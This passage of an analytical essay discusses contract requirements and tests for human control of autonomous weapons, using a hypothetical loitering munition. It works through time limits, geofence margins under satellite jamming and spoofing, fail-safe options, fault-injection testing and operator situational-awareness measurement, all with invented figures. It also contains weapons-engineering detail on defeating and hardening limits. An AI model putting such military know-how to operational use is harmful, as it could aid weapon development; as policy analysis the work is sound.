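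A drafter can usually avoid this problem by naming an action the weapon must take at the limit. For example, "The munition shall not attack after 30 minutes" becomes "The munition shall disarm its warhead no later than 30 minutes after launch", which a tester can time. INCOSE also asks for measurable targets, a range of acceptable values for each quantity, and explicit timing in place of words such as "until" and "eventually".

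Fasano and Silva make a similar adjustment for testing. Their definition covers "any conditions", but their test plan is meant to show only that forbidden behaviour does not occur under defined conditions. The contract has to list those conditions, which for a weapon should include an enemy trying to defeat the limit.

### When the authority to attack runs out

Stumborg and colleagues devote 19 of their 565 questions to the duration and area of a mission. One asks whether a switch disables the system's autonomous functions after a set time. The earlier time-limit clause for the munition does roughly this by requiring the warhead to disarm within 30 minutes, but only if the munition has not attacked. This creates a problem for attacks that begin just before the deadline. At cruising speed, a munition that starts its dive 900 m from a tank takes 30 seconds to reach it. If the dive began at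 29 minutes 50 seconds, the warhead might disarm on the way down, wasting the munition. If the software instead counted the dive as an attack, the strike would come after the deadline. To avoid both outcomes, the munition's authority to start an attack has to expire before the warhead disarms, by at least the time the longest dive takes.

A time limit also needs a clear starting point. "Launch" could mean the operator's command or the moment the munition leaves its tube, and a fault could separate the two by several minutes.

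A chosen target can also go out of date long before the mission ends. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether the operator's selection has an expiry time, after which the system alerts the operator to select and verify targets again. The hypothetical munition normally finds its own targets, but suppose the operator can also point it at a particular tank. If the tank is moving at 10 m/s and low cloud hides it for two minutes, it could be anywhere within 1.2 km of where the operator last saw it. That circle covers about 4.5 km², nearly a fifth of the square, and the next armoured vehicle the munition finds there may be a different one. After 30 seconds, the circle covers only about 0.3 km².

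A fuller time clause might read as follows, again with invented figures:

> The munition shall lock out new attacks within 29 minutes 30 seconds of leaving the launch tube and disarm its warhead within 30 minutes of leaving it. If the munition has not begun its dive within 30 seconds of an operator's latest approval of a particular vehicle, it shall then abandon that target. Each limit shall hold in at least 99 per cent of flights, with the radio link cut, satellite navigation jammed or falsified, and any one onboard computer restarted in flight. The supplier shall demonstrate each limit with 90 per cent confidence in flights with dummy warheads, timed by the test range's own instruments.

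A writer who followed the INCOSE guide strictly would split this into separate statements, so that a pass on one limit could not mask a failure on another.

The clause does not establish whether 30 seconds is the right lifetime for an approval. The operator would have to keep reconfirming if approvals expired sooner, and an operator who supervises four munitions has only 15 seconds a minute for each. But a longer lifetime gives the tank more time to disappear and another vehicle more time to take its place.

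### Keeping the munition inside the square

A geofence is a boundary in software that the weapon must not cross or must not attack beyond. It works well while the weapon receives satellite navigation signals, which an enemy will try to jam. Without those signals, the weapon has to estimate its position from its speed, its heading and camera images of the ground, and the error in that estimate grows as it flies.

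If jamming lasts 10 minutes, a munition flying at 30 m/s travels 18 km in that time. If its position error is 1 per cent of the distance flown, it may be 180 m from its computed position, so the boundary needs a margin of at least 180 m.

The munition also needs room to turn. Flying at 30 m/s and banked at 30 degrees, it turns in a circle with a radius of about 160 m (30² ÷ (9.81 × tan 30°)). Allowing one second for the software to react adds 30 m. A tailwind of 12 m/s would carry the munition towards the boundary throughout the turn and raise the room needed from about 190 m to about 310 m.

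The 1 per cent figure is a quite demanding assumption. One per cent of 30 m/s is 0.3 m/s, and a wind error of that size would carry the munition the whole 180 m off course in 10 minutes. With no correction for a 12 m/s wind, it would end up 7.2 km off in the same time, further than the square is wide. The contract should also state whether 1 per cent is a typical error or an upper bound, because about half of all flights would exceed a typical error.

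False signals are worse than jamming because a jammed receiver usually detects that it has lost its signal, while a receiver fed false signals gives a plausible position. If the enemy suddenly shifts that position by 3 km, the munition can detect the error by comparing the position with its own estimate. But a shift that grows by 0.3 m/s looks the same as ordinary navigation error. It also would not trigger a rule about losing satellite navigation, so it could continue for the whole flight and reach 540 m after 30 minutes.

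| Situation | Position error | Room to react and turn | Margin at each edge | Share of the square left to fly in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed for 10 minutes, no wind | 180 m | 190 m | 370 m | 73% |
| Jammed for 10 minutes, 12 m/s wind | 180 m | 310 m | 490 m | 65% |
| Deceived for 30 minutes, 12 m/s wind | 540 m | 310 m | 850 m | 44% |

Requiring protection against slow deception therefore keeps the munition out of more than half the square, unless the buyer pays for better navigation. The commander could draw a larger square to compensate, but would then be responsible for everything inside it.

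The limit has to cover the target's position as well as the munition's, because a munition inside the square can detect and hit a tank outside it. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a system can still engage a target that leaves the location where the operator verified it, or whether it immediately ceases action. Supporters of fixed limits should want it to stop, because the commander approved attacks only inside the square. Suppose the tank is 200 m from the boundary and heading towards it at 10 m/s. It will cross in 20 seconds, so a 30-second dive that begins now would hit it 100 m outside. The munition should predict this and hold off. If it has already begun a dive and the tank speeds up enough to leave the square before impact, the munition should turn away while it still can.

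Some commanders will dislike this rule, since a crew that worked out where the boundary lay could escape by driving over it. The rule also needs a cut-off, because a munition cannot turn away at the last instant. The area clause below sets it at 3 seconds before impact:

> While its warhead is armed, the munition shall stay inside the square set before launch, except in the last 3 seconds before impact. It shall strike only vehicles that were inside the square 3 seconds before impact. After 10 minutes without satellite navigation, it shall disarm its warhead within 5 seconds and fly to a landing point set before launch. Each limit shall hold in at least 99 per cent of flights, in winds of up to 12 m/s, with satellite navigation jammed or falsified from any moment after launch. The supplier shall demonstrate each limit with 90 per cent confidence in flights with dummy warheads, and the test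 range shall measure positions with its own trackers.

The first sentence applies only while the warhead is armed, so that the munition can fly to the square and leave it. The last sentence is needed because a munition with false position data would record a flight entirely inside the square while it was somewhere else.

### What the weapon does at the limit

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that can't stay within its limits to end the engagement or get further operator input, but it doesn't specify what an engineer should do with an aircraft full of explosive.

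Each option has a drawback. To fly home to a landing point 9 km away, the munition needs at least five more minutes of battery. Destroying it in the air drops debris on anyone below. If it is disarmed and lands in a field, the enemy or a child could find the explosive. The contract has to specify one of these options and a fallback, since the munition may be too damaged or too low on power to carry out the first choice.

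Stumborg and colleagues also ask about a "soft" switch, which disables the autonomous functions but lets an authorised person restore them. This would be useful if the munition briefly crossed the boundary and came back. But it gives the enemy something new to attack, and gives a commander under pressure a way to keep extending the mission. They also ask whether the commander is told when a higher authority has overridden a disabling switch. A buyer who wants a fixed limit should probably allow no override in flight, and let the commander launch a second munition after reassessing the area.

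Treaties on mines offer precedents for numerical limits on how long a weapon may stay active and how often it may fail to switch itself off. A 1907 Hague convention allowed unanchored contact mines at sea only if they became harmless within an hour of the user losing control of them. A 1996 protocol set maximum failure rates for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and with a backup that deactivates the mine, no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

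In 1997 a large majority of states decided that requiring anti-personnel mines to destroy or deactivate themselves was not enough, and banned the mines outright. The ICRC nevertheless treats the mine rules as a starting point for autonomous weapons. If the user cannot monitor such a weapon and stop it in time, the ICRC wants it to have an effective means of destroying or neutralising itself, plus a backup that deactivates it.

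### Trying to break the limits

Flying the munition around a quiet test range would show very little about either clause. Fasano and Silva call for stress tests and fault injection, in which testers deliberately break something and watch what the system does.

To test the geofence, testers would start jamming satellite navigation at launch on some flights and in the middle of the search on others. The hardest moment is probably when the munition has flown almost 10 minutes without satellite navigation and is heading for the edge of the square with a tailwind. Testers would also feed the munition false positions, as sudden jumps and slow drifts. Because false satellite signals can mislead nearby aircraft, testers can send them to the receiver by cable while a simulator supplies the rest of the flight, then confirm a sample of the results in the air.

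Clock tests should concentrate on faults rather than drift, since an ordinary quartz clock gains or loses far less than a second in half an hour. A computer that restarts in the 20th minute and begins counting from zero would dangerously give the munition 50 minutes instead of 30. Satellite signals also carry the time, so false ones could set the clock back by an hour. A frozen clock would never reach the limit. One remedy is a second timer with its own battery, which starts when the munition leaves the tube, does not use satellite time and cuts power to the fuze at the time limit. Testers would then disable each timer in turn and check that the other still disarms the warhead.

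Testers should also switch off the sidecar in flight. If the sidecar works only by blocking forbidden actions, the munition would then continue without any limits. A safer design makes the fuze depend on a continuous permission signal from the sidecar, so that the warhead disarms when the signal stops. Testers should repeat these tests after software updates, even if the limits haven't changed, because new mission software could slow a shared computer enough to delay the turn at the boundary.

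### Three objections

Since no number of successful flights can prove that a munition will never break its limits, both clauses require success in only 99 per cent of flights. An army that launched 1,000 munitions that just met this threshold should expect about ten to leave their squares. Design can reduce the risk below the level that testing can verify. If two timers each fail in one flight in a hundred, and their failures are independent, both will fail in only one flight in 10,000. This calculation does not hold if the timers share a battery or a faulty line of code.

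Shared parts are also the main weakness of the sidecar. Fasano and Silva accept organisational or contractual independence without requiring a separate physical system. A sidecar from another company could therefore run on the same computer and read the same satellite receiver as the mission software. A false signal would then give both the wrong position, and the sidecar would approve an attack outside the square. The buyer could require a second source of position, such as a camera that matches the ground to a stored map, though an ordinary camera may fail in darkness or cloud.

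Prohibitions that depend on recognising a target are harder to enforce and test than limits on time or area. The paper's examples of negative requirements include forbidden types of target. If the sidecar relies on the mission software's labels, it will allow an attack on an ambulance that the mission software has labelled as a tank. If the sidecar recognises targets itself, the buyer has a second learned system to test.

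The third objection is that even a munition that stays inside its square and its 30 minutes can kill civilians who entered the square after launch. A bus travelling at 50 km/h could arrive from 25 km away in that time, so a commander who saw an empty square at launch knows little about who will be there at the end. The ICRC says that features such as self-deactivation do not by themselves meet an attacker's legal duty to take all feasible precautions.

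### Why the size of the box matters

Supporters of fixed limits can reply that the boundary is meant to limit how much can change between the commander's decision and the strike, not to detect the bus. A 2020 SIPRI paper on its work with the ICRC describes the concern that autonomy puts more distance in "time, space and understanding" between a human decision to use force and its consequences. Limits on duration and area directly restrict the distance in time and space.

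Fixed limits also matter legally. According to the ICRC, users who can't know what an autonomous weapon will strike must make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. It adds that relevant changes become likelier and larger as the area and time increase. SIPRI (2023) likewise says that the people legally responsible must be able to reasonably foresee and limit the weapon's behaviour and effects. Stumborg and colleagues worry, for the same reason, that a long or wide-ranging mission can invalidate the risk assessment made before it.

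Tighter limits on area and time can greatly shrink the zone from which a vehicle could enter the permitted area before time runs out. If the limits are a 5 km square and 30 minutes, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h in a straight line could reach the square from anywhere in a zone of about 2,500 km². With a 2 km square and 5 minutes, the zone is about 92 km², and a reconnaissance drone has a much better chance of checking it before launch. Real roads would make both zones smaller.

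However, the munition can fly in only 36 per cent of the smaller square. In five minutes without satellite navigation it flies 9 km, so its position error falls to 90 m, but it still needs 310 m to turn in the wind, which makes a total margin of 400 m at each edge. Stumborg and colleagues suggest dividing a large area into smaller ones with uniform conditions and assigning one system to each. An army that did this would need more munitions, and more operators if each operator still had to supervise four.

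Beyond tighter limits on time and area, the ICRC wants a treaty to confine these weapons to places where civilians are absent and to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. It points out that armed forces already use most existing autonomous weapons in roughly this way. The munition's target type would satisfy the condition on targets, but neither the time clause nor the area clause addresses whether civilians are present.

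Governments have moved towards the idea of limiting time and area but have not agreed on binding limits. Under the *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. The group's chair reported to the United Nations (2026) that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after agreeing on elements of a possible international instrument. In November a review conference gave experts two more years to develop the instrument but did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The draft gives no figures for duration or area, so for now each buyer has to choose its own.

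A contract can at least set maximum limits on area and time. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a system can recognise that its assigned area is too large for reliable autonomous operation. The munition's contract could turn this question into a requirement that the control station reject any square with sides longer than 5 km and any time limit over 30 minutes, which a tester could check in an afternoon. The right limits for a particular attack may be far lower, because they depend on the roads, the traffic and how recently someone has looked at the area, and the supplier can't know any of these when it signs the contract.

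## The case for leaving human control to commanders and field trials

Some officials and scholars think human control belongs mainly with commanders, who exercise it when they plan a mission, set the rules of engagement, train operators and order the launch. In their view, the right amount of control varies by mission, so a specification that fixes it for the weapon's whole service life will often be wrong. A separate argument, now influential in the Pentagon, is that long specifications delay useful weapons and that exercises and combat are a better guide to which ones are worth buying.

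### Judgment before launch

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, makes the clearest argument for leaving human control to commanders. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09 in 2023, reads the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" as requiring an informed human decision before anyone uses force. The drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop".

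Horowitz's main example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. A person normally controls it, but if more missiles arrive than one person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode and it engages them by itself. Horowitz counts two human judgments here, the commander's decision to authorise the gun and the operator's decision to switch it to automatic. The amount of human involvement can change within a minute on the same ship, so a contract could hardly state one correct amount.

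Horowitz also imagines an air-to-air missile for use where the enemy jams all communications. After a pilot launches it, its seeker uses a vision algorithm to look for a target, and nobody can call it back. In Horowitz's view, only its smarter seeker distinguishes it from today's radar-guided missiles. A contract term that required every attack to be stoppable would exclude both kinds of missile. Horowitz similarly objects to the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons have.

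Horowitz rejects a single standard of supervision for every weapon, but a commander's approval still doesn't make any weapon acceptable. Horowitz thinks autonomy is easiest to justify where the battlefield is "cleaner", and that an autonomous tank would need much more human oversight and a narrower mission than an aircraft hunting bombers. The loitering munition, which searches for vehicles among roads and villages, is closer to the tank. Horowitz would also make the armed services prove that a weapon works and that troops can use it lawfully, so a contract would still have plenty to specify.

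Tan notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in the field. Commanders can evidently supply human control that the weapon itself doesn't require. But a later commander could remove that control with an order, without anyone altering the weapon.

### How an advance control directive would work

If people make the judgments before launch, somebody has to record them in a form the machine can follow. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a document for this purpose. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argues that people should deliberate beforehand because they cannot do so at machine speed, and because their attention drifts when a machine does almost nothing for hours.

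The advance control directive is modeled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients set out which treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. In an advance control directive, a commander would set out what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene.

For the loitering munition, the commander would first rehearse the mission in a simulator with legal advisers and specialists in technology, simulation and operations. They would speed up the dull parts and slow down the fast ones, perhaps spending ten minutes on a 30-second dive and stopping to discuss what should happen if a bus pulls up beside the tank. They would use these rehearsals to choose which actions to allow and which conditions trigger each one.

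The commander would then sign the directive. Devitt suggests that the directive describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it is suited to, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations that apply, and the commander's goals and how much risk the commander will accept. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records to keep for later review, and would separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander has authorised.

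In flight, the munition would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and carry out the actions authorised for them. It would record its actions and send the record when communications returned. The team would use that record to revise the next directive. Devitt expects the first directive for a weapon to be laborious and later ones to draw on a growing library.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical comparison also gives reason for caution. There is a lot of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations go deep enough to anticipate those changes. War is at least as hard to predict. Devitt replies that engineers can limit what a machine does, and that the machine won't revise what the commander signed.

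That reply depends on the machine recognising which scenario it is in. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies a truck with 95 per cent confidence when the enemy has put out cardboard wheels. A munition could follow its directive and still attack the wrong thing. Devitt also compares the commander to a patient whose consent is invalid because doctors withheld important facts. A commander who knows the munition's average error rate, but not its error rate in fog, is in a similar position.

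### When the machine interprets the order

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase for a looser arrangement. It builds on mission command, in which commanders set a mission's purpose and limits and subordinates decide how to carry it out. The paper proposes extending this approach to machines and gives a fictional example.

A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences make a helicopter too dangerous. The commander sends the soldier to a field hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle, which offers three routes with different speeds and risks of detection. The commander picks the middle one and tells the vehicle to prioritise concealment over speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must "notify me with a recommendation". The vehicle repeats the mission and main constraints back to the commander,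 then sets off.

A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, but it takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the notification partway through and approves. On a 40-minute drive, the vehicle would have exceeded its limit by 48 seconds to save a life, and most people would probably forgive the excess.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a commander would expect from a human subordinate. But if the loitering munition behaved this way, it could attack a tank outside the square because the operator was out of contact. Hepworth and colleagues intend their framework to cover autonomous weapons too, and they write elsewhere in the paper that machines should act within certified bounds. They don't explain how a machine would know which bounds it may relax. Devitt's machine, by contrast, cannot deviate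 from what the commander authorised.

The commander's order was also incomplete. "Notify me" could mean "tell me and carry on" or "tell me and wait", and the order didn't cover what to do if the message failed. A human driver would fill such gaps with training and common sense, but a supplier has to fill them with software, so the buyer needs to decide in advance what the software should do.

### What the supplier still has to build

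Both versions of meaningful human command therefore need particular equipment. Hepworth and colleagues say that the machine needs the commander's intent in a form it can process, and that the two must be able to send information to each other. A commander can't forbid attacks near a village if the control station has no way to enter the village's location. The table lists some decisions a commander might make about the loitering munition, with invented figures.

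| Commander's decision | What the supplier has to build | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks within 200 m of a village | A map for drawing forbidden zones, and software that obeys them | Park a dummy tank inside a zone |
| Attack only groups of three or more armoured vehicles | A way to enter this condition, and a refusal if the software cannot apply it | Enter some conditions that the software can apply and some that it cannot |
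| Stop searching if the radio link fails for two minutes | A stored instruction for a lost link | Cut the link during the search |
| The munition may change its route but may never leave the square | Separate settings for limits it may relax and limits it may not | Block every route that stays inside the square |
| Launch only after checking the order | A read-back of the order as the munition has stored it | Corrupt one value during the transfer |

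These requirements leave the amount of control to the commander, who could draw ten forbidden zones or none. The contract would only guarantee that the weapon accepts and obeys the commander's limits, which answers much of Horowitz's objection to a single standard. The supplier would also have to report error rates for each set of conditions, because the decision to launch would otherwise be uninformed.

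Some mission command language can't be converted into testable requirements. Hepworth and colleagues treat shared understanding between commander and machine as essential, but they admit that researchers have not measured or even defined the machine's side of it. A requirement that "the munition shall understand the commander's intent" would be no more testable than one for "appropriate" judgment. A tester would have to check the read-back and the behaviour instead.

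Devitt also wants commanders to help shape a weapon's limits and safeguards while engineers are still developing it. National Defense University's *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military* similarly argues that legal and ethical constraints work better when built into interfaces, escalation thresholds and command workflows than when enforced by occasional outside review.

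The Pentagon tends to answer questions about control by pointing to responsibility. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports an official's statement that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That is a sensible legal rule, but a commander can be responsible for a weapon that does not respond to orders. Devitt worries about people who take the blame for a system's decisions after their role has shrunk so far that they can no longer tell what is happening or affect it.

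### The case for speed

The argument for field trials is mostly about speed. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators on 19 May 2026 that American troops would "pay the price in combat" if the country lost its technological lead. The hearing transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), includes an example of the method he favours, the Pentagon's trial of the LUCAS, a cheap attack drone, in a theatre of war. The trial sped up development and helped turn the drone into a formal, funded programme. An Army official told the same hearing that new equipment now emerges from other countries' wars in days or weeks, and that one of the Army's guiding principles is "speed is more important than perfection".

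At that hearing Michael also said that policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating". Senator Joni Ernst had asked if the department had formally reviewed whether its rules were keeping pace, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The administration wanted $55 billion for its main autonomous warfare group in fiscal year 2027, about 240 times the $225 million of the year before. Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reports that Michael cited better technology, what adversaries could now do and the lessons of the war with Iran. He said the rules would have to allow for different levels of risk and would probably change more often than before. His examples of autonomy ranged from clearing mines to intercepting hypersonic missiles from space. In the remarks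 Military Times reported, he did not call for an end to human judgment.

The strongest official statement of the case for speed is the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. In it the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department tells officials to remove "blockers" in testing, certification and contracting, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. It measures success by continuous field experiments, with feedback from operators within days. A system's future funding will depend largely on how much troops use it and how it affects their missions.

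The same strategy calls for the newest commercial AI models to reach troops within 30 days of their public release. Munition software is a different product, but if it changed that often, a supplier that repeated the 230 flights needed to show 99 per cent reliability for each version would have to fly almost eight a day to finish before the next one was due. Supporters of specifications need to answer this objection, and their best answer is probably to repeat only the tests whose results an update could affect.

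The targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 has a new chapter on the future of targeting, according to Bloomberg News, which reviewed the unpublished text. The chapter suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and says AI needs "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which it does not supply. Commanders remain responsible for "priorities, effects, and timing" whatever automated tools they use. The doctrine thus combines a battlefield case for speed with the case for command. It also envisages people monitoring attacks that AI initiates, so someone must design the screen they use to do this.

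Project Agincourt puts the case for speed into practice. Its leaders are Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has led the development of uncrewed systems. In a letter of 19 October they promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", because commanders must be able to use them in combat. That is a fair criticism of buying any system that has been verified but not validated. They also want regional commanders to choose their own mix of weapons, since the Pacific and Europe call for different ones, MeriTalk reports.

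It is less clear that the rules on human control cause much of the delay. Horowitz says that Directive 3000.09 doesn't restrict research, prototyping or experiments, and that any weapon should meet its requirements. In his account, officials are the obstacle because they wrongly believe that the directive bans autonomous weapons or requires a human in the loop. Correcting that mistake would save time without removing any tests.

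### Whether the January memorandum dropped human judgment

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the January memorandum "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. The January memorandum's public text does not support this, as it never mentions Directive 3000.09, autonomous weapon systems or human judgment. The June presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive, which would make little sense if its central rule had already been removed. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS that month also treated the directive as current policy.

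Human Rights Watch still has some grounds for concern. The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the new board could try to waive parts of it. Lawyers might dispute whether a board run by an under secretary can set aside a document that the deputy secretary approved. The memorandum also orders the chief digital and AI officer to align all existing AI policy guidance with it, and outsiders cannot check its classified annex. The Arms Control Association claims more cautiously that the order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints.

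Congress could write the requirement into a law that the board couldn't override. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS. But the bill doesn't specify what that judgment would involve.

### Hits in combat and orders to stop

Combat is a poor test of whether an operator can stop a weapon, even though it is a good test of whether the weapon can find and destroy tanks. Suppose the army launches 1,000 munitions in a war, and 20 of them start to attack something they shouldn't. Operators notice ten of these in time and order them to break off, and all ten obey. The army can then be 90 per cent confident only that the order works at least 79 per cent of the time (0.794^10 ≈ 0.10). The 980 correct attacks don't affect this figure, because nobody tried to stop them.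 On a test range, the army could give the order on every flight and demonstrate 95 per cent reliability with the same confidence in 45 flights, if every munition obeyed.

The army might never learn about the ten wrong attacks that operators missed. If a munition hits a farmer's lorry behind enemy lines, its last video frame may look much like one from a hit on a military lorry, and nobody can inspect the wreck. The army might even count the attack as a success.

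Evidence from the field also arrives after somebody has taken the risk. NOTUS reports that US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the 2026 war with Iran, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. Bloomberg News reported that an estimated 120 children were killed. Neither report attributes the strike to an autonomous weapon, but the case illustrates how a person can approve an attack based on bad information, and how the error can be discovered only afterwards. A trial could have put an out-of-date entry in a practice target list to see whether anyone caught it.

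Supporters of speed can answer that delay also kills people. Soldiers who wait two years for a perfect munition must face the armoured vehicles without it, and no test range can reproduce everything an enemy will try. This is a good reason to accept some uncertainty about range or accuracy, which will soon become clear in combat, but a weaker reason to skip tests of the stop order, since combat seldom shows whether it works and testers can check it fairly cheaply on a range.

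### What each side would accept as proof

Horowitz would look for proof of human control mostly in the decision to launch. Investigators would check whether the commander had the authority to use force and understood how the weapon would behave in those conditions, and whether the weapon had passed its tests and legal review. Devitt would add evidence about the commander, such as scores for probabilistic reasoning and decision-making in simulated missions. A munition that nobody could recall after launch might satisfy both if the commander had knowingly accepted that risk for a suitable mission.

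West and Strasiser would rely on results from competitions, exercises and combat. These could include human control, but the winner of a contest depends on what its organisers score. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the new command's official mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and to win "the cost exchange". The mission does not mention human control. If judges count only tanks destroyed per million dollars, a munition that cannot receive a stop order could win.

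Supporters of contract terms want a trial, with conditions and a pass mark set beforehand, that gives operators a reason to stop an attack and tests whether the weapon obeys. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 similarly argued that an approval button does not demonstrate control, and they asked about the time available to intervene and about records that others can audit (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

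A field competition could produce this evidence too. Organisers could send a marked ambulance into the square during some runs, without warning the operators, and deduct points for every attack that went ahead. They could jam the radio in other runs and check whether each munition followed its commander's instructions for a lost link. They would first have to decide how quickly a munition must break off an attack and how many failures would disqualify it, and a contract needs the same numbers. Project Agincourt's leaders want the new command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, but their October letter did not say when operational testing would start.

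## Can the operator's awareness and understanding be measured?

If an operator in a field trial lets a munition hit a marked ambulance, evaluators can't tell from the hit alone what went wrong. The control station may not have shown the ambulance, or it may have shown it while the operator was watching another feed. Or the operator may have seen the ambulance and assumed the munition would turn away. A contract has to treat these failures separately, because the supplier can prevent only the first without the army's help.

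A contract might require that the control station display certain information, that the operator take it in, or that the operator understand why the weapon acts as it does. Display is the easiest of these to test, since a requirement such as "The control station shall show each munition's position, intended target and time to impact within 1 second of any change" needs only a test signal and a stopwatch. Whether the operator takes the information in and understands the weapon also depends on training, experience and fatigue, which the army largely controls. Meeting Directive 3000.09's requirement for a "readily understandable" interface therefore depends on both the supplier, which builds the interface, and the army, which trains the operators.

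### Three levels of awareness

Situational awareness is the operator's grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. Buyers often ask for it without specifying how to measure it. In *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023), three researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, found that military systems are commonly required to maintain or improve it, but that testers measure it inconsistently and rarely objectively.

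They recommend a model by Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with machines. Endsley divides awareness into perception, comprehension and projection. Suppose an operator is supervising four munitions and the third starts following a white van. The operator perceives the van on the screen, comprehends that it isn't an armoured vehicle, and projects that the munition will hit it in about 30 seconds. An operator who fails at any of these will probably not stop the attack.

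Automation can weaken comprehension in particular. Green and colleagues cite an experiment by Endsley in which people who monitored a fully automated system understood the situation less well than people who worked with partial automation or none. Operators of autonomous weapons may have the same problem, since they mostly monitor. Experience only partly helps, because experts read a scene faster than novices but can miss details that contradict their expectations.

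Testers can't infer an operator's awareness from a mission's results alone. Good awareness makes a good decision more likely but doesn't guarantee one, and a mission can go well by luck. For example, if an operator falls asleep and all four munitions still find tanks, a test scored only on results would give that operator a perfect score.

### Stopping the simulation to ask questions

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures awareness directly. Operators carry out a mission in a simulator. At moments they can't predict, the simulation stops, the screens go blank, and they answer questions about the scene. Testers compare the answers with the simulator's record, and a higher share of correct answers means better awareness.

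*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combines the findings of 14 earlier reviews, recommends SAGAT as the best current practice. In one of those reviews, SAGAT detected expected differences in awareness, such as those between a good display and a poor one, in about 86 per cent of 152 studies. Endsley, who wrote that review, also invented SAGAT, but no rival measure has nearly as much evidence behind it.

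The questions have to fit the job, so testers first interview experienced operators to work out which decisions they make and what they need to know for each one. This process is called goal-directed task analysis. For the loitering munition, it might produce questions like these.

| Level | Questions when the simulation stops |
|---|---|
| Perception | Which munitions are following a vehicle? Which have lost satellite navigation? |
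| Comprehension | Is any munition following something other than an armoured vehicle? Which munitions no longer have enough battery to reach the landing point? |
| Projection | Which munition will strike next? Will its target leave the square before impact? |

With these questions, the army could write a criterion such as the following, whose figures are again invented:

> Thirty operators shall each supervise four munitions in four simulated missions of 30 minutes, while answering a radio call at least once a minute. The buyer shall choose the operators at random from the units that will use the munition, and the operators shall complete the supplier's five-day course before the test. Each mission shall stop three times without warning. At each stop, all screens shall go blank and the operator shall answer two questions on each level of awareness. At three of the twelve stops, one munition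 shall be diving at something other than an armoured vehicle. An operator passes by answering at least 20 of the 24 questions on each level correctly and by identifying that munition all three times. At least 28 of the 30 operators shall pass.

The rule about the wrongly diving munition exists because an average can hide the mistakes that matter most. Without it, an operator could answer 21 of 24 comprehension questions correctly, a score of 88 per cent, and miss all three attacks that someone needed to stop. The separate pass marks for each level similarly prevent an operator from making up for poor projection with good perception.

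The criterion also fixes the operators' workload and training. Otherwise, a supplier could test operators who each supervise one munition in silence, or use its own engineers as the operators. The supplier should know which subjects the questions will cover, because it has to design the screen around them, but it should not know when the simulation will stop. The missions alone would take 60 hours of simulator time, which costs much less than hundreds of live flights. If 28 of the 30 operators pass, the army can be 90 per cent confident that at least 80 per cent of similar operators would pass.

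If only 20 pass, the army and the supplier will argue over whether the screen or the soldiers caused the failures. To settle this, the same operators could repeat the test with a control station the army already uses. Green and colleagues recommend such a comparison for any system that is supposed to improve awareness. If the operators do well on the old station and badly on the new one, the supplier would find it hard to blame the soldiers.

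### What freezing distorts and what works in live trials

Blanking the screen means the test partly measures memory. An operator who knows where to find the time to impact, and checks it when needed, may not remember the figure once the screen is blank. Pausing for questions gives tired operators a rest. Operators also learn from the questions what the testers consider important, so by the third mission they may watch the battery levels more closely than they would in combat.

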